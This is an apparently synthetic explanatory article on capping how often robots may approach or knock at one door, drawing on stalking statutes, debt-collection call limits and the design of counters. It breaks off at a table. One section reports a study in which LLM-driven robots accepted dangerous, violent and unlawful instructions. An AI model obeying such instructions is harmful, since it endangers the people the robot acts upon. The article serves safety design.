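# Frequency caps and cooldowns on robot approaches, knocks and noise at a location

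## Harassment by repetition, and what a limit on visits is meant to stop

A frequency cap on robot visits limits how many times robots may come to one door, or make noise there, within a stated period. Like the existing limits on debt collectors, it is meant to protect people from contact that becomes oppressive through repetition. Delivery robots, drones and household robots act on orders from customers or owners. A safety filter, which is software that checks an order before the robot carries it out, usually checks what the robot is told to do, while a cap limits how often robots may do it.

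Suppose a man has fallen out with a former partner and can use a robot that walks to an address and knocks. At eight in the morning he tells it to go to her door, knock and come back. He repeats the order every ninety minutes until half past six in the evening, for a total of eight visits. The robot touches nobody and makes no threats, but by evening the woman inside has good reason to be frightened. Someone who read only one of the eight orders would find no reason to refuse it, since couriers, neighbors and relatives knock on doors all day.

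A filter that checks orders one at a time cannot catch harassment by repetition. If it passes an order at 8:00, and nothing in the order or the scene has changed by 18:30, it will pass the order again. To refuse an eighth visit, the filter needs some record of the previous seven. A cap uses about the smallest record that would work, which is a count of visits and a clock.

### What the rule counts

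A robot makes an *approach* when it comes within a set distance of a door or person that is its destination. Rolling past on the way to the house next door does not count. A *noise event* is a distinct sound or burst of sound from a robot that people at the location can hear. A *knock* is a noise event made on the door, and three quick raps count as one knock. Each of the eight visits therefore adds one approach and one noise event.

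A *frequency cap* is the maximum number of counted events allowed in a set period, called the *window*. For example, a cap might allow three approaches to one door in 24 hours. A fixed window runs from midnight to midnight, when the count resets to zero, while a sliding window always covers the last 24 hours. A *cooldown* is the minimum time between one counted event and the next.

A cap limits the number of visits in a day, and a cooldown spaces them out. On the ninety-minute schedule, a cap of three a day with no cooldown allows the visits at 8:00, 9:30 and 11:00 and blocks the other five. A four-hour cooldown with no cap allows the visits at 8:00, 12:30 and 17:00. Both allow three visits, but the cap alone leaves them all in one morning. If the man placed an order every ten minutes, day and night, the cap alone would still hold him to three visits, all within twenty minutes. The cooldown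 alone would allow six in 24 hours, some of them in the middle of the night. A rule with both would allow three a day, at least four hours apart. These are *residual visits*, the unwanted visits that a harasser can still make while staying within the limit.

### Which robots can already reach a home

Few robots now on the street could carry out this kind of harassment in full. The ones common in residential neighborhoods are delivery robots the size of a picnic cooler, which have no arm to knock with but can arrive, wait and make a sound. Jacobs, in *The rise of delivery robots is sparking vandalism, protests, and debate*, puts Serve Robotics' fleet at roughly 2,000 machines, up from about 100 a year earlier. Its rivals Starship Technologies and Coco have fleets in the low thousands. Serve's chief executive said that 99.8% of scheduled deliveries finish successfully, so a malicious order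 to somebody else's address would very probably arrive.

None of the complaints Jacobs lists is about repeated visits to a home. More than three thousand Chicago residents signed a petition against the robots because the machines clutter sidewalks and endanger pedestrians, and most of the aggression in the article comes from people who kick or grab them. The eight-visit case is a prediction based on what the robots can do, not on recorded incidents.

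### What robot-safety research has tested

Researchers have anticipated the use of robots against people at home. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) studies robots that take instructions through a large language model. It cites earlier work in which Hundt expected perpetrators to use robots, on the spot or from a distance, for intimidation, coercion, blackmail and domestic abuse. It also summarizes work by Winkle and Mulvihill on how an abuser might use a robot as an avatar or a tool, to act on or watch the victim, or might hurt someone by damaging a robot they cherish. The man with the knocking robot is using it as a tool in this sense, though the case is mild.

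Azeem and colleagues gave several language models free-form instructions and found that the models accepted dangerous, violent and unlawful ones. Those models are now generations old, and current ones may well refuse more, but the experiments did not test for harm that comes from repetition. The deliberate abuses that the paper highlights, such as taking away a person's mobility aid, are wrong the first time, and a model can recognize the wrong from a single instruction. The paper's separate tests for discrimination also score each prompt on its own. A model could refuse every openly harmful instruction and still send a robot to the same door eight times.

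Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) come closer to the problem in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, though their paper is a taxonomy of risks and a research agenda rather than a set of tests. Repeated knocking fits well into one of their categories, contextual hazards, which includes cases where safety depends on a situation that unfolds over time. It fits their account of misuse less well, because that account centers on prompts crafted to get past a robot's checks or push it outside its intended operating conditions, whereas the man in the example gives a plain order that would be harmless from almost anyone else. Sinha and colleagues also observe that a robot can feel unsafe without creating any physical hazard, but they mainly have in mind a user who cannot predict the machine, and hardly consider a person on the other side of a door.

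### Two acts in North Dakota

Criminal law already covers harm caused by repetition. Stalking and harassment statutes punish a *course of conduct*, a series of acts that a court judges together and that may be unlawful even if each act alone is lawful.

The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1429* (2025) extended that idea to robots. Both chambers passed it without a dissenting vote, and the governor signed it on April 23, 2025, according to the Assembly's overview, *HB 1429*. The bill defines a course of conduct as a pattern of "two or more acts evidencing a continuity of purpose", and it expressly includes acts that someone carries out through a robot under his or her "direct control". The pattern is this kind of stalking only if it is intentional, is directed at a specific person, frightens, intimidates or harasses that person, would cause a reasonable person to react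 the same way, and serves no legitimate purpose. The bill's definition of a robot covers almost anything that senses, processes and acts, including remotely piloted aircraft.

The bill does not define "direct control". Somebody who steers a robot with a handset and watches through its camera has direct control on any reading. Everyday cases are doubtful, such as a customer who orders a delivery through an app and has no say in the route, or an owner who sets a recurring errand and goes to bed. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1613* (2025), a bill on police robots from the same session, suggests how a court might draw the line. It defines "remotely" as directly controlled by human action and decisions, and "autonomously" as operating without direct human control. Under those definitions, a robot that finds its own way to the door is autonomous, and the sentence about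 direct control would not cover it. Those definitions apply only to the chapter on police use, however, so a court need not adopt them.

The gap may be narrower than it looks. The definition "includes" acts with a directly controlled robot, but it doesn't necessarily exclude other kinds. Placing an order is itself a person's act, so two orders placed to frighten somebody could count as two acts even without the sentence about robots.

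The bill also created a separate harassment offense for a person who, with intent to frighten or harass, "uses a robot to engage in offensive conduct with no legitimate purpose". This offense doesn't require direct control or repetition, so one visit could be enough. The same section punishes telephone calls only if the caller repeats them, unless they are threatening, anonymous or coarse. A prosecutor must still prove the intent, and the section also doesn't define "offensive conduct".

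Intent is harder to prove when a harasser uses a company's software to send a robot to someone's door. In *Artificial Intelligence and Stalking and Harassment*, a law review blog post, Stewart asks whether a sender's subjective intent would still matter under federal law if third-party software delivered the communication, and leaves the question open.

*Commonwealth vs. William P. Johnson* (Cordy, 2014), a Massachusetts case with human visitors, suggests one thing a limit on visits is meant to stop. William and Gail Johnson had fallen out with a neighboring family over a plan to develop land, and they enlisted a handyman to play "pranks" on them. He advertised free golf carts at the family's address, first come, first served, and thirty to forty strangers turned up that afternoon. A second advertisement, for a motorcycle, brought about twenty late-night phone calls every ten minutes. The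 Johnsons argued that they had not directed their conduct at the victims, but the state's highest court disagreed and upheld the convictions for criminal harassment.

The strangers had an honest reason to come, and the Johnsons controlled none of them. The reasoning would change little if delivery robots had come instead, but that is an inference from people to machines and from one state's statute to another's. The Johnsons' campaign also included menacing messages sent directly to the family, so the court did not have to decide whether the visits alone would have been enough. The prosecution alleged four acts of harassment and counted posting the golf-cart advertisement as the first, so thirty or forty arrivals at the door were legally part of a single act.

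### Three acts in Massachusetts, and a bill on robots

The statute in the Johnson case, the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 43A*, punishes a willful and malicious pattern of conduct or series of acts over a period of time. The conduct must seriously alarm a specific person and be enough to cause a reasonable person substantial emotional distress. *Criminal Harassment* (2024), the state's jury instruction on this crime, requires at least three separate acts, one more than North Dakota does. The defendant must have intended each act to target the victim.

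Under the instruction, prosecutors must show that the cumulative effect of the conduct seriously alarmed the victim, but they need not show that any single act did. The notes to the instruction cite a stalking case to show that a jury can infer malice from largely innocuous conduct if the whole course of conduct makes it seem more sinister. In another case, a man kept visiting the bar where a woman worked and stared at her without speaking. Knocking on a door and leaving is similar conduct.

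The acts must also be separate, with at least a brief period between them, though no particular length is required. *Criminal Harassment* cites a case in which someone drove past the plaintiff's home three times within a very short period, and the court treated the passes as one continuous act.

Massachusetts has been considering the House of Representatives' *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), or H.5444, which is mostly about robots that carry weapons. A shorter clause would make it unlawful to knowingly use a robotic device to threaten a crime, to criminally harass another person in violation of section 43A, or to physically restrain someone. Section 43A's three-act minimum would apply to the harassment offense. The bill avoids North Dakota's difficulty over control because it covers devices that operate at a distance from their operator or supervisor on commands, in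 response to sensor data, or both. This includes self-driving couriers as well as machines steered by a person.

The harassment clause would change less than its subject suggests, because it applies only to conduct that already violates section 43A. The maximum jail term for a first offense would be the same two and a half years, and the maximum fine would be lower, at $1,000 instead of $5,000. But the bill would let individuals sue for damages and an injunction, and recover attorneys' fees if they win.

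The House passed H.5444 by 155 votes to 1 on May 20, 2026. The bill went to the Senate Committee on Ways and Means the next day, and LegiScan's bill-tracking record, *MA H5444* (2026), listed no further action at the end of August. By then the usual deadline for formal sessions, July 31, had passed. Healy (2026), in *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*, reported that new rules let lawmakers hold formal sessions after July on bills in conference committees, which reconcile House and Senate versions. A bill still waiting for its first Senate vote does not qualify. H.5444 therefore looks stalled as a standalone bill, though before the deadline the law firm Mintz suggested, in *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics*, that legislators might fold the proposal into a larger package such as the economic development bill.

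### What the thresholds mean for a cap

Under a cap of three visits a day with a cooldown of several hours, a harasser's second visit on the first day may complete a course of conduct in North Dakota, with one visit still allowed. In Massachusetts, the third visit may do so. Eight knocks in a quarter of an hour might be one continuous act, like the three drive-bys, but visits four hours apart are separate acts under any interpretation. The cooldown makes the day easier to live through, but it also spaces the permitted visits in the way the Massachusetts rule requires.

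Lowering the daily cap does not solve the problem, because neither state requires the acts to happen on the same day. Even one visit a day reaches North Dakota's minimum number of acts on the second day and Massachusetts's on the third. Only a lifetime limit of one visit per door would stay below both minimums, and no delivery service could work under that limit.

A cap can just as easily stop legitimate visits. A household that orders breakfast, groceries, a prescription and dinner in one day receives four approaches, none of which is harassment. If the cap refuses the dinner delivery, that is a *false block*, a legitimate visit that the limit stops. A counter records only arrivals and their times, but the statutes depend on the purpose of the acts, the person they target and the alarm they cause.

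A cap therefore limits the number of visits but does not decide whether they are harassment. An operator should not treat three visits as acceptable just because its software allowed them, and staying under the limit is no defense for a harasser. The cap still reduces the visits by the man in the example from eight a day to three, unless he finds a way around the counter.

Under another provision of North Dakota's stalking law, if a person has actual notice that someone does not want contact and attempts it anyway, the attempt is prima facie evidence of intent to stalk. That is enough to establish the intent unless the defense rebuts it. Once the woman has told the man to stop, his next order is such evidence, even though a cap of three a day would still allow the robot to go.

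## Limits already in force on how often people may be called or visited

Debt collection rules are the closest working model for a cap on robot visits. Collectors have a lawful reason to contact people, and much of the harm comes from repetition, as it does with a robot that knocks. Regulators in the United States and Australia have both set numbers for how much contact is acceptable. Their rules cover human collectors, and the American numbers cover only telephone calls, so they apply to robots only by analogy.

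The US Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977 forbids collectors to make a telephone ring repeatedly or continuously with intent to annoy, abuse or harass. Congress did not specify how many calls are too many, and the courts never agreed on a number. One federal court found that 11 calls in six weeks plausibly showed intent to harass, while another ruled for a collector that had called 149 times in two months. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) cites both cases in *Debt Collection Practices (Regulation F)* (2020), the rule that set specific numbers and took effect on November 30, 2021.

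### Seven calls, then seven quiet days

The CFPB's *§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct* limits how often a debt collector may call a person about a particular debt. The collector may call no more than seven times in seven consecutive days, and must wait seven days after a telephone conversation with the person about the debt before calling about it again. The regulation's official commentary includes many worked examples.

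The seven-call limit is a frequency cap with a sliding window. In one of the examples, a collector calls on April 1 and six more times by April 7. The collector may call again on April 8, because the April 1 call is then outside the window. The seven quiet days are a cooldown that only a conversation starts. The day of the conversation counts as the first day, so a collector who talks to someone on August 14 has to wait until August 21. The cooldown applies even if the debtor placed the call.

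The CFPB reasoned that a debt collector who has just spoken to someone has less need to call again soon, and that another call is more likely to annoy them. The same reasoning applies well to knocking on doors. Once someone answers the door, a robot courier has usually finished its errand, so a sender who wants it to go straight back should have to explain why.

An unanswered call counts toward the limit if it made the telephone ring, and so does a "ringless" voicemail, which goes directly into the mailbox. A call that gets a busy signal does not count. The test is roughly whether the call reached the person's telephone, even if nobody picked up. By the same test, an unanswered knock should count as much as an answered one.

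### A presumption in both directions

The law presumes that a collector obeyed the ban on harassing calls if it stayed within both limits, and that it broke the ban if it exceeded either one. Evidence about the particular case can rebut either presumption.

The CFPB had proposed a fixed limit with a few exceptions in 2019. Consumer advocates objected that a collector could place all seven calls in quick succession and still comply. Collectors objected that a fixed limit would stop useful calls, such as a warning that the debtor is about to lose a house or car. The CFPB concluded that it could not foresee every case that deserved an exception, so it kept the numbers but turned them into presumptions, accepting that this made the outcome of a dispute harder to predict.

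The commentary lists facts that may cause a collector to lose a case even if it stayed within the limits. One is making calls close together, such as two unanswered calls to the same number within five minutes, or seven calls in one day. Another is what the debtor has already told the collector, such as a request not to be contacted again, a refusal to pay or a denial of the debt. Past abuse by the collector, such as threats, obscene language or calls at inconvenient hours, also counts against it. No single fact on the list is decisive, and a court may consider others. The court also assumes that collectors intend the natural consequences of what they do, which makes intent easier to prove in a way that the number of calls alone does not.

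Other facts can excuse a collector who exceeded the limit. The law may have required the extra call, the call may have been part of an active lawsuit over the debt, or the debtor may have asked for information. A call can also be excused if the debtor had to hear at once to avoid a loss outside the collector's control. The CFPB gives the example of a collector who learns on Monday that a payment has failed and calls to warn that the creditor will charge a late fee after Tuesday. In another CFPB example, a collector calls about a "one-time only" discount that supposedly expires the next day, although it could have made the same offer all month. The exception does not cover that call because the collector invented the deadline.

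The seven-call limit, applied literally to the eight-visit day, would allow the seven visits from 8:00 to 17:00 and block only the one at 18:30. The woman could argue that seven visits in one day showed an intent to harass, but only after they had happened. The conversation rule would block the other seven visits if she opened the door at 8:00 and spoke to the man through the robot, but it would never take effect if she stayed away from the door out of fear.

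A presumption also depends on somebody being willing to bring a case. Goodwin's *Debt Collection And Debt Settlement* reports nine enforcement actions over debt collection in 2025, down from 16 in 2024, and the law firm expected even fewer from the CFPB in 2026. The 2025 cases were mainly about student-loan relief schemes and invented debts, not frequent calls. Debtors can still sue collectors themselves under the 1977 statute, but a suit takes time and money.

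New York City instead sets a strict limit, which Mondaq's *New York City Adopts Sweeping SHIELD Debt Collection Rule* (2026) describes as three contact attempts in any seven days, counting calls, emails and texts together, effective September 1, 2026. A collector in the city cannot argue that a fourth attempt was justified, although it could under the federal presumption. That makes the rule easier to build into software but more likely to stop a call that the debtor would have wanted.

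### What the seven calls leave out

Some calls do not count toward the cap. The main exclusion covers calls to a person who has given consent directly to the collector. It lasts at most seven days, and ends sooner if the person withdraws consent, consented for a shorter time, or has a conversation with the collector about the debt. In the CFPB's example, a debtor writes on a Thursday that the collector can call to discuss repayment options. The collector places eight unanswered calls between the following Monday and Wednesday, and none of them counts, although the debtor probably expected only one or two. The exclusions also cover calls that never connect and calls to certain other parties, such as the debtor's attorney or the creditor.

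Emails and texts have no numerical limit, but they and any combination of channels are subject to a general ban on conduct whose natural consequence is to harass, oppress or abuse. The commentary describes a collector who places seven unanswered calls in a week, which is within the limit, and also sends several unsolicited emails that would be lawful on their own. The bureau considers the combined effect likely to be harassment. A robot operator faces the same problem if it counts knocks but ignores messages the same sender shows on the robot's screen or sends through the delivery app.

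State attorneys general wanted a numerical limit on electronic messages too, and some commenters pointed out that such messages cost almost nothing to send. The CFPB declined because few collectors used them and it had too little information to choose a limit. Some commenters replied that evidence was lacking only because the practice was not yet common. Evidence for a cap on robot visits is also lacking, since the recorded complaints about delivery robots concern sidewalks, not doorsteps. An operator that waits for evidence of harassment before choosing a cap will set one only after people have been harassed.

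The regulation is strictest when a person objects. If someone tells a collector to "stop calling", the collector may not telephone again, however few calls it has made. This is a prohibition rather than a presumption, with narrow exceptions that let the collector respond once by telephone if the person later calls it, and make contact that another law requires. A person can also refuse calls to one telephone number but allow them to another, much as a resident might accept robots at the front gate but not at the door.

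### Twenty-one calls to one person

The largest weakness in the American rule is that the limit applies to each debt rather than each person. In an example from the CFPB's own commentary, a collector is pursuing one person over a medical debt and two credit card debts. It places 21 unanswered calls in seven days, assigns seven to each debt, and is still presumed to have complied. Because an unanswered call has no subject, the collector may count it toward whichever debt is still under the limit.

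The cooldown also applies to each debt separately. If the collector and the debtor talk only about the medical debt, the seven-day pause covers only that debt, and the collector can keep calling about the credit cards. Consumer advocates calculated that a collector with seven of a person's accounts could call 49 times a week. Other commenters calculated 56 calls a week for eight medical bills, which can all come from one incident. In a survey that the CFPB cited, 73% of the people whom creditors or collectors had contacted about a debt had heard about two or more in the previous year, though not necessarily from the same company.

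The bureau considered and rejected a limit per person. It argued that creditors could get round such a limit by giving each debt to a different collector, and that collectors might work through the debts one at a time, which would prolong the process. It also accepted that there were legitimate reasons to handle debts separately, since many creditors require it and some debtors would find it confusing to discuss several debts in one call. The one exception is that student loans a servicer had managed under a single account number count as one debt.

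The objection about different collectors is a good one, but it applies only if each collector keeps its own count. A count per person shared by all collectors would avoid the problem, though competitors would have to exchange records about the people they call. The bureau's choice also lets a single collector multiply the limit and make 21 calls on its own.

A robot operator would copy the flaw if it gave each order its own allowance. Someone who sent a coffee, a leaflet and a parcel to the same address would have three allowances, and the person inside would hear every knock. A daily cap that looks strict can also permit many visits over a week. Three visits a day adds up to 21 a week, the volume of telephone calls that made consumer groups protest.

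### Why seven

The CFPB called its limits "reasonable policy judgments" in light of the evidence and the competing interests. The rulemaking record contains no experiment or calculation that produces the number seven. Consumer advocates commonly asked for three attempts a week per person, and more than a thousand commenters wanted one conversation and two attempts. Many collectors thought seven was too low, and one proposed 15 attempts per debt based on its own data.

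The bureau's survey evidence favored the consumer side. Nearly 90% of people who reported more than three contacts a week felt that this was too often, as did 74% of those who reported one to three and even 22% of those who reported less than one. The bureau noted, correctly, that a person can find calls too frequent without the collector having broken the law, so the limit of seven was never an estimate of what people find tolerable.

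A commissioner of the Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces the debt-collection statute, argued that each additional call in a week is less useful to the debtor, who is less likely to answer and learn anything. It may be more useful to the collector, because it adds to the pressure to pay. In the commissioner's view, by the sixth or seventh call the main effect is to harass the debtor.

Collectors answered that they needed many attempts because people are hard to reach. A trade group said one member needed an average of 20 attempts to reach a consumer. Another collector, which typically had several possible phone numbers for each person, gave a figure of 50 to 75 calls. Of the arguments for a limit of seven, this one applies least to delivery robots. A robot has one address, and the person who ordered the delivery is usually expecting it. If nobody comes to the door, a second attempt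 may be reasonable, but a seventh would be hard to justify.

One nonprofit group worried that collectors would treat a safe number of calls as a target and call more often than before. Because the limit is only a presumption, a collector who makes the full number of calls in a week can still lose in court, which reduces that danger. A harasser who learns that software will release exactly three robots a day has no such worry and will probably use all three.

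The call limits have not changed since. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026) lists no revision of them among the bureau's plans as of July. The planned debt collection rule concerns which companies count as large enough for the bureau to supervise.

### Complaints since the limits took effect

Complaints give little sign that the limits solved the problem. In 2019, 55% of complaints about collectors' communication tactics concerned frequent or repeated calls, and 29% concerned contact that continued after a request to stop. In 2024, the third full year under the rule, the shares were 51% and 34%, according to the CFPB's annual report on debt collection (2025). However, these shares would be the same if complaints of every kind had halved, so they cannot show whether people now receive fewer calls.

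The annual report can also be used for a rough comparison of calls, which have a numeric limit, with electronic messages, which don't. Frequent or repeated contact was the subject of 58% of complaints about electronic messages, compared with 51% of complaints about calls. This is consistent with the call limit helping a little, but the gap is small, and different people complain about different things.

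Raw complaint totals are even weaker evidence. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reported that the bureau received 6.6 million complaints of all kinds in 2025, more than double the 3.2 million of 2024. The bureau blamed credit repair firms and social media influencers for misusing the portal. Money's *Debt Collector Call Complaints Surge* reported that 47% of complaints about collection calls described them as abusive, threatening or harassing, roughly four times the volume of early 2024. It suggested that scams might explain part of the rise, and scammers who invent debts have no reason to obey a limit on calls.

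### Australia's separate limit for visits

The American rule sets no numerical limit on in-person visits. Australia's *Debt collection guideline* (2021), issued jointly by the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission and the country's financial regulator, recommends no more than one face-to-face contact a month, and only as a last resort when calls, emails and letters have failed. It also recommends that collectors contact a debtor no more than three times a week or ten times a month.

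Exceeding these recommended limits is not in itself an offense, but Australian law forbids undue harassment and coercion, and too many contacts can amount to either. Three contacts a week would come to about 13 a month, so a collector who uses the full weekly allowance reaches the monthly limit before the month ends.

The Australian and American limits count different things. In Australia, voicemails, letters, emails and texts all count, so a voicemail, an email and a text about the same matter make three contacts. An unanswered call with no message is only an attempted contact and does not count toward the limit, although constant attempts can still be harassment. The American approach fits a robot at a door better, because a person who hides in the kitchen while the machine knocks has not been "contacted" in the Australian sense, yet she has had the whole experience that a cap is supposed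 to limit. The Australian limits repeat the American mistake of applying per account, though under the guideline, collectors should discuss several accounts in one contact where possible.

The rules for home visits go well beyond a count:

- The collector should ask permission first where possible, state the purpose and agree on a time. If the debtor refuses, the visit must not happen.
- Visits belong between 9 am and 9 pm, with none on national public holidays. Telephone calls may start at 7:30 am on weekdays.
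- A collector must leave at once when asked.
- Before or after a visit, the collector should not stay near the home long enough to suggest surveillance.

The last of these matters more for a robot than for a person, because a delivery robot carries cameras and may wait on the sidewalk for its next order.

Current official sources differ slightly on these limits. The ACCC's web page for the public still describes home visits as a last resort and gives a maximum of three telephone calls a week or ten a month, but the guideline applies those numbers to every kind of contact except visits. Consumer Protection WA's *Making contact with a debtor*, a state agency's summary of the guideline last updated in November 2024, allows face-to-face contact once a fortnight. The figure to use is the guideline's own recommendation of no more than once a month.

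In 2003 the Federal Court of Australia went further and ordered Esanda Finance to limit its agents to five personal visits over the entire period of collection. Visits that the customer requested did not count, and a customer who made a repayment agreement and broke it could receive five more. The order shows that a total with no periodic reset can work when the visitor has a single purpose that eventually ends. A grocery service has no such end point, but a sender the resident has never dealt with might reasonably face a limit of this kind.

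These rules allow ten contacts a month but only one visit, which is the closest they come to a ratio for weighing telephone calls against knocks. The ratio is only a rough guide for other kinds of visit, because a debt collector on the doorstep can humiliate someone in front of the neighbors and a parcel delivery usually does not. It is still a reason to set the limit for visits that nobody in the house wants well below whatever seems tolerable for calls.

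### Rules a robot operator could adopt

Robot operators can borrow only some of these rules, for two reasons. First, a debt collector decides whether to call and is legally responsible for the call, whereas with robots the sender decides on the visit and the operator keeps the count. Second, a court can judge a collector's seventh call months later, but software has to release or hold a robot before it leaves. Software for debt collectors can already apply a limit in advance. DebtCol, an Australian vendor, sells a system that locks a case once contacts reach the limit its user has set, which turns a recommended limit into a hard stop.

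An operator could build on both countries' rules as follows:

1. Give each door a single allowance, however many orders or errands lie behind the visits.
2. Set a weekly or monthly limit alongside the daily one, so that the full daily allowance does not return every morning.
3. After somebody has answered the door, hold further visits from the same sender for several days unless the resident asks for one.
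4. When a resident asks for the visits to stop, stop them, whatever remains of the allowance. Deliveries that the resident orders can continue.
5. Presume that an order over the limit is wrong, and let a member of staff release it only for a reason on a short written list, such as a legal duty or a loss to the resident that cannot wait. A deadline that the sender made up is not a reason.
6. Look for trouble below the limit as well. Two visits within five minutes deserve a check, and so does a sender who combines permitted visits with a stream of messages.
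7. Send a robot only where a message would not do. It should leave when someone tells it to, and it should not wait for its next job within sight of the house.

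## Building the counter: what is counted, against what, and by which method

A programmer implementing a rule such as "three approaches to one door in 24 hours" must decide what adds one to the count, whose count it goes on, how past visits drop off, and which computer keeps the record. Each decision changes how many robots reach the door.

### When a robot has arrived

A delivery robot may pass hundreds of doors on the way to one. The easiest way to exclude the doors it only passes is to count just the destination named in the order. Operators' records often mark the moment of arrival too. The *Mobility Data Specification*, a format in which vehicle operators report trips to cities, has a delivery robot event called "order_drop_off", which means that the vehicle is waiting at the customer's place. This is close to the definition of an approach.

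A counter that read only this event would miss some robots. The specification also has trip types for robots that are mapping, displaying advertisements or roaming, and any of these could stop outside a house with nothing to drop off. A household robot may have no order record. To count these robots, the counter needs a test based on position and time. Android Developers' *Create and monitor geofences*, a guide for phone apps that react to places, describes two triggers. "Enter" fires as soon as a device crosses into a circle around a location, while "dwell" fires only if the device stays inside for a set time. The guide recommends "dwell" for apps that get too many alerts when people drive past.

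A robot counter could likewise record an approach once a robot has spent 30 seconds within three meters of a door. Any sound the robot makes at the door should count immediately, because otherwise it could knock and leave within ten seconds without being counted. The guide's circle is less useful because its radius should be at least 100 meters, which takes in dozens of front doors on a street of row houses.

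### Knocks, failed visits and refused orders

Three quick raps are one knock, but software needs a number for "quick". A workable rule starts a new noise event after ten seconds of silence, and also whenever the current event has lasted ten seconds. Without the time limit, a robot that tapped every nine seconds for an hour would make a single noise event. With it, the same hour contains about 200. (Loudness is a separate problem, which belongs with the measurement of sound.)

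A failed visit should count if the robot reached the door, just as an unanswered call counts under the American debt collection rule. The *Mobility Data Specification* makes this fairly easy to apply because it distinguishes a customer cancelling a reservation from one cancelling while the robot is waiting. But a robot is also "stopped" while it picks up food at a restaurant, so the counter must check that a drop-off event came before the cancellation.

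Web engineers have limited requests to servers for decades but have not settled whether refused requests should count toward the limit. Polli, Martinez and Miller (2026), in *RateLimit header fields for HTTP*, a draft internet standard, leave open whether unsuccessful requests use up a client's allowance. Guan (2026), in *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems*, states in a footnote that blocked requests count, but the accompanying pseudocode records only allowed requests.

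If refused orders counted against the door, the man in the example could place an order every hour, have them all refused, and keep the woman's groceries away indefinitely. Refusals should therefore count against the sender's account and never against the door. A refused order should also have no later effects, so it must not sit in a queue and go out as soon as the limit allows. The *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for controlling what AI agents do through software tools, similarly requires that a request over the limit create no drafts or side effects.

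### What to attach the count to

The *counting key* is whatever the count belongs to. Polli and colleagues call it a partition key and mention keys per user, per application, per resource, or some combination. The *OpenPort Protocol* requires combining the agent's credential with its network address to limit the damage from a stolen credential. A robot operator has six main candidates for the key.

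| Counting key | What it is good for | Main weakness | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Slowing down one persistent sender | A new account starts at zero | A login |
| Robot | A household robot that makes every visit itself | A fleet can send a different machine each time | The robot's own log |
| Operator | Giving each company a clear duty | Every extra company adds another allowance | The company's dispatch records |
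| Door | Matching what the resident experiences | Households behind one door share a count | An address matched to a fixed identifier |
| Building | Limiting traffic and noise in a shared hall | One busy household can use up everyone's allowance | A list of the homes in each building |
| Person | Protecting someone at work or at a friend's home | The operator must identify and follow people | A name, or face recognition |

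The door is the best main key for the counter, because the woman hears every knock, regardless of the sender or machine. Counting by order would repeat the flaw in the American call limits, which count calls separately for each debt. The operator should also keep a count for each pair of sender and door. Without it, the software cannot apply the rule that a sender must wait several days after somebody has answered.

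Counting visits per account is a useful addition but weak on its own, because a harasser can spread visits over several accounts. Counting visits per person visited would protect the victim best, and someone with a restraining order might choose to register for it. Applying this count to everyone would require robots to recognize the people they meet, which is a worse intrusion than most of the visits it would prevent.

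### From a written address to a door

A count per door works only if the software can tell when two differently written addresses are the same place. Gaere and von Wangenheim (2026), in *MESSY STREETS*, tested twelve geocoders, the services that turn a written address into map coordinates, on 1,000 addresses copied unchanged from websites. Google Maps returned a result for every one. Nominatim, an open-source geocoder, returned nothing for about 32% of them. It requires every word to match, so a suite number such as "Ste 410" can make the search fail. The researchers examined twenty of the failures by hand, and all of them worked once they had corrected the text.

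If a counter treats unmatched address text as a new place, each odd spelling of the same address gets its own three visits. An operator should hold any order with an unmatched address until software or a member of staff has matched it.

A successful match may still be far too coarse. At their finest level of scoring, Gaere and von Wangenheim counted a result as correct if it fell in the right map cell, an area of roughly 1.2 by 0.6 kilometers. Google Maps was correct for 88% of addresses and Nominatim for 56%. Such a cell can hold thousands of homes, and some of the test addresses had no house number, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a geocoder finds the right door.

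A permanent property number avoids most of these problems. In Britain, local authorities give each property a Unique Property Reference Number (UPRN), according to Ordnance Survey, the national mapping agency. *The UPRN lifecycle* (2015), by GeoPlace, which maintains the national address list, describes how alternative and former addresses stay attached to the same number, which is never reused. Orders to "Rose Cottage" and "14 Mill Lane" would then add to one count if they are the same house. When a building is split into flats, it keeps its number as the "parent" and each flat gets a "child" number. A counter can use the child number for the household and the parent number for the building.

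Neither number identifies a street door. GeoPlace's *Complex and grouped property type examples* describes a shop at 27–29 with six flats above it, which residents reach by two street doors. The guidance creates a record for the shop and one for each flat, but none for the doors. If each door serves three flats, as the numbering suggests, a cap of three visits a day per door would allow each household one delivery a day.

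Approaches should therefore count against the flat named in the order, with a higher limit for the building. The sound of one flat's bell should count against that flat, but a knock on the shared door reaches all three households and should count against each of them. This also gives operators a reason to use the individual bells.

### When the position is uncertain

Satellite positioning is unreliable for identifying which door a robot is at. In *Accurate Pedestrian Tracking in Urban Canyons*, Dubiner, Ren and Manduchi (2026) tested an iPhone on six walking routes among tall buildings in San Francisco. With satellites alone, the median error was 13.6 meters, and the phone placed the walker on the correct sidewalk only 47% of the time. Adding the phone's motion sensors and a map of buildings and streets raised the share of correct sidewalk placements to 80%.

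The improvement would not help much in telling neighboring doors apart. Doors on the same side are spaced along the street, and in that direction the combined method had a larger median error than satellites alone, 9.0 meters against 6.2. A row house can be five or six meters wide, so either error could place the robot at the wrong house in the record. The routes were deliberately difficult, and two ran through a covered bus station. A delivery robot with cameras and a detailed map should do better on a quiet street. Still, a contributor to *Trip data for delivery robots*, a public discussion about the *Mobility Data Specification*, put satellite error at 5 to 50 meters, depending on the device and the operator.

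The safest approach is to count the visit against the address on the order and use the robot's position only as a check. If the robot stops well away from that address, a staff member should review the case. When there is no order and the robot stops between two doors, the visit should count against both. A neighbor may occasionally lose a delivery as a result, but without this rule a robot could stand on the boundary and use up neither address's allowance.

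### Four ways to count

Counting methods with the same nominal limit can allow very different patterns of visits in a day. Suppose the man's software places an order every minute, a robot arrives at once each time, and he starts at whatever hour suits him best. The table lists the visits each method would allow, assuming there were no recent visits.

| Method | Visits let through | Long-run rate |
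|---|---|---|
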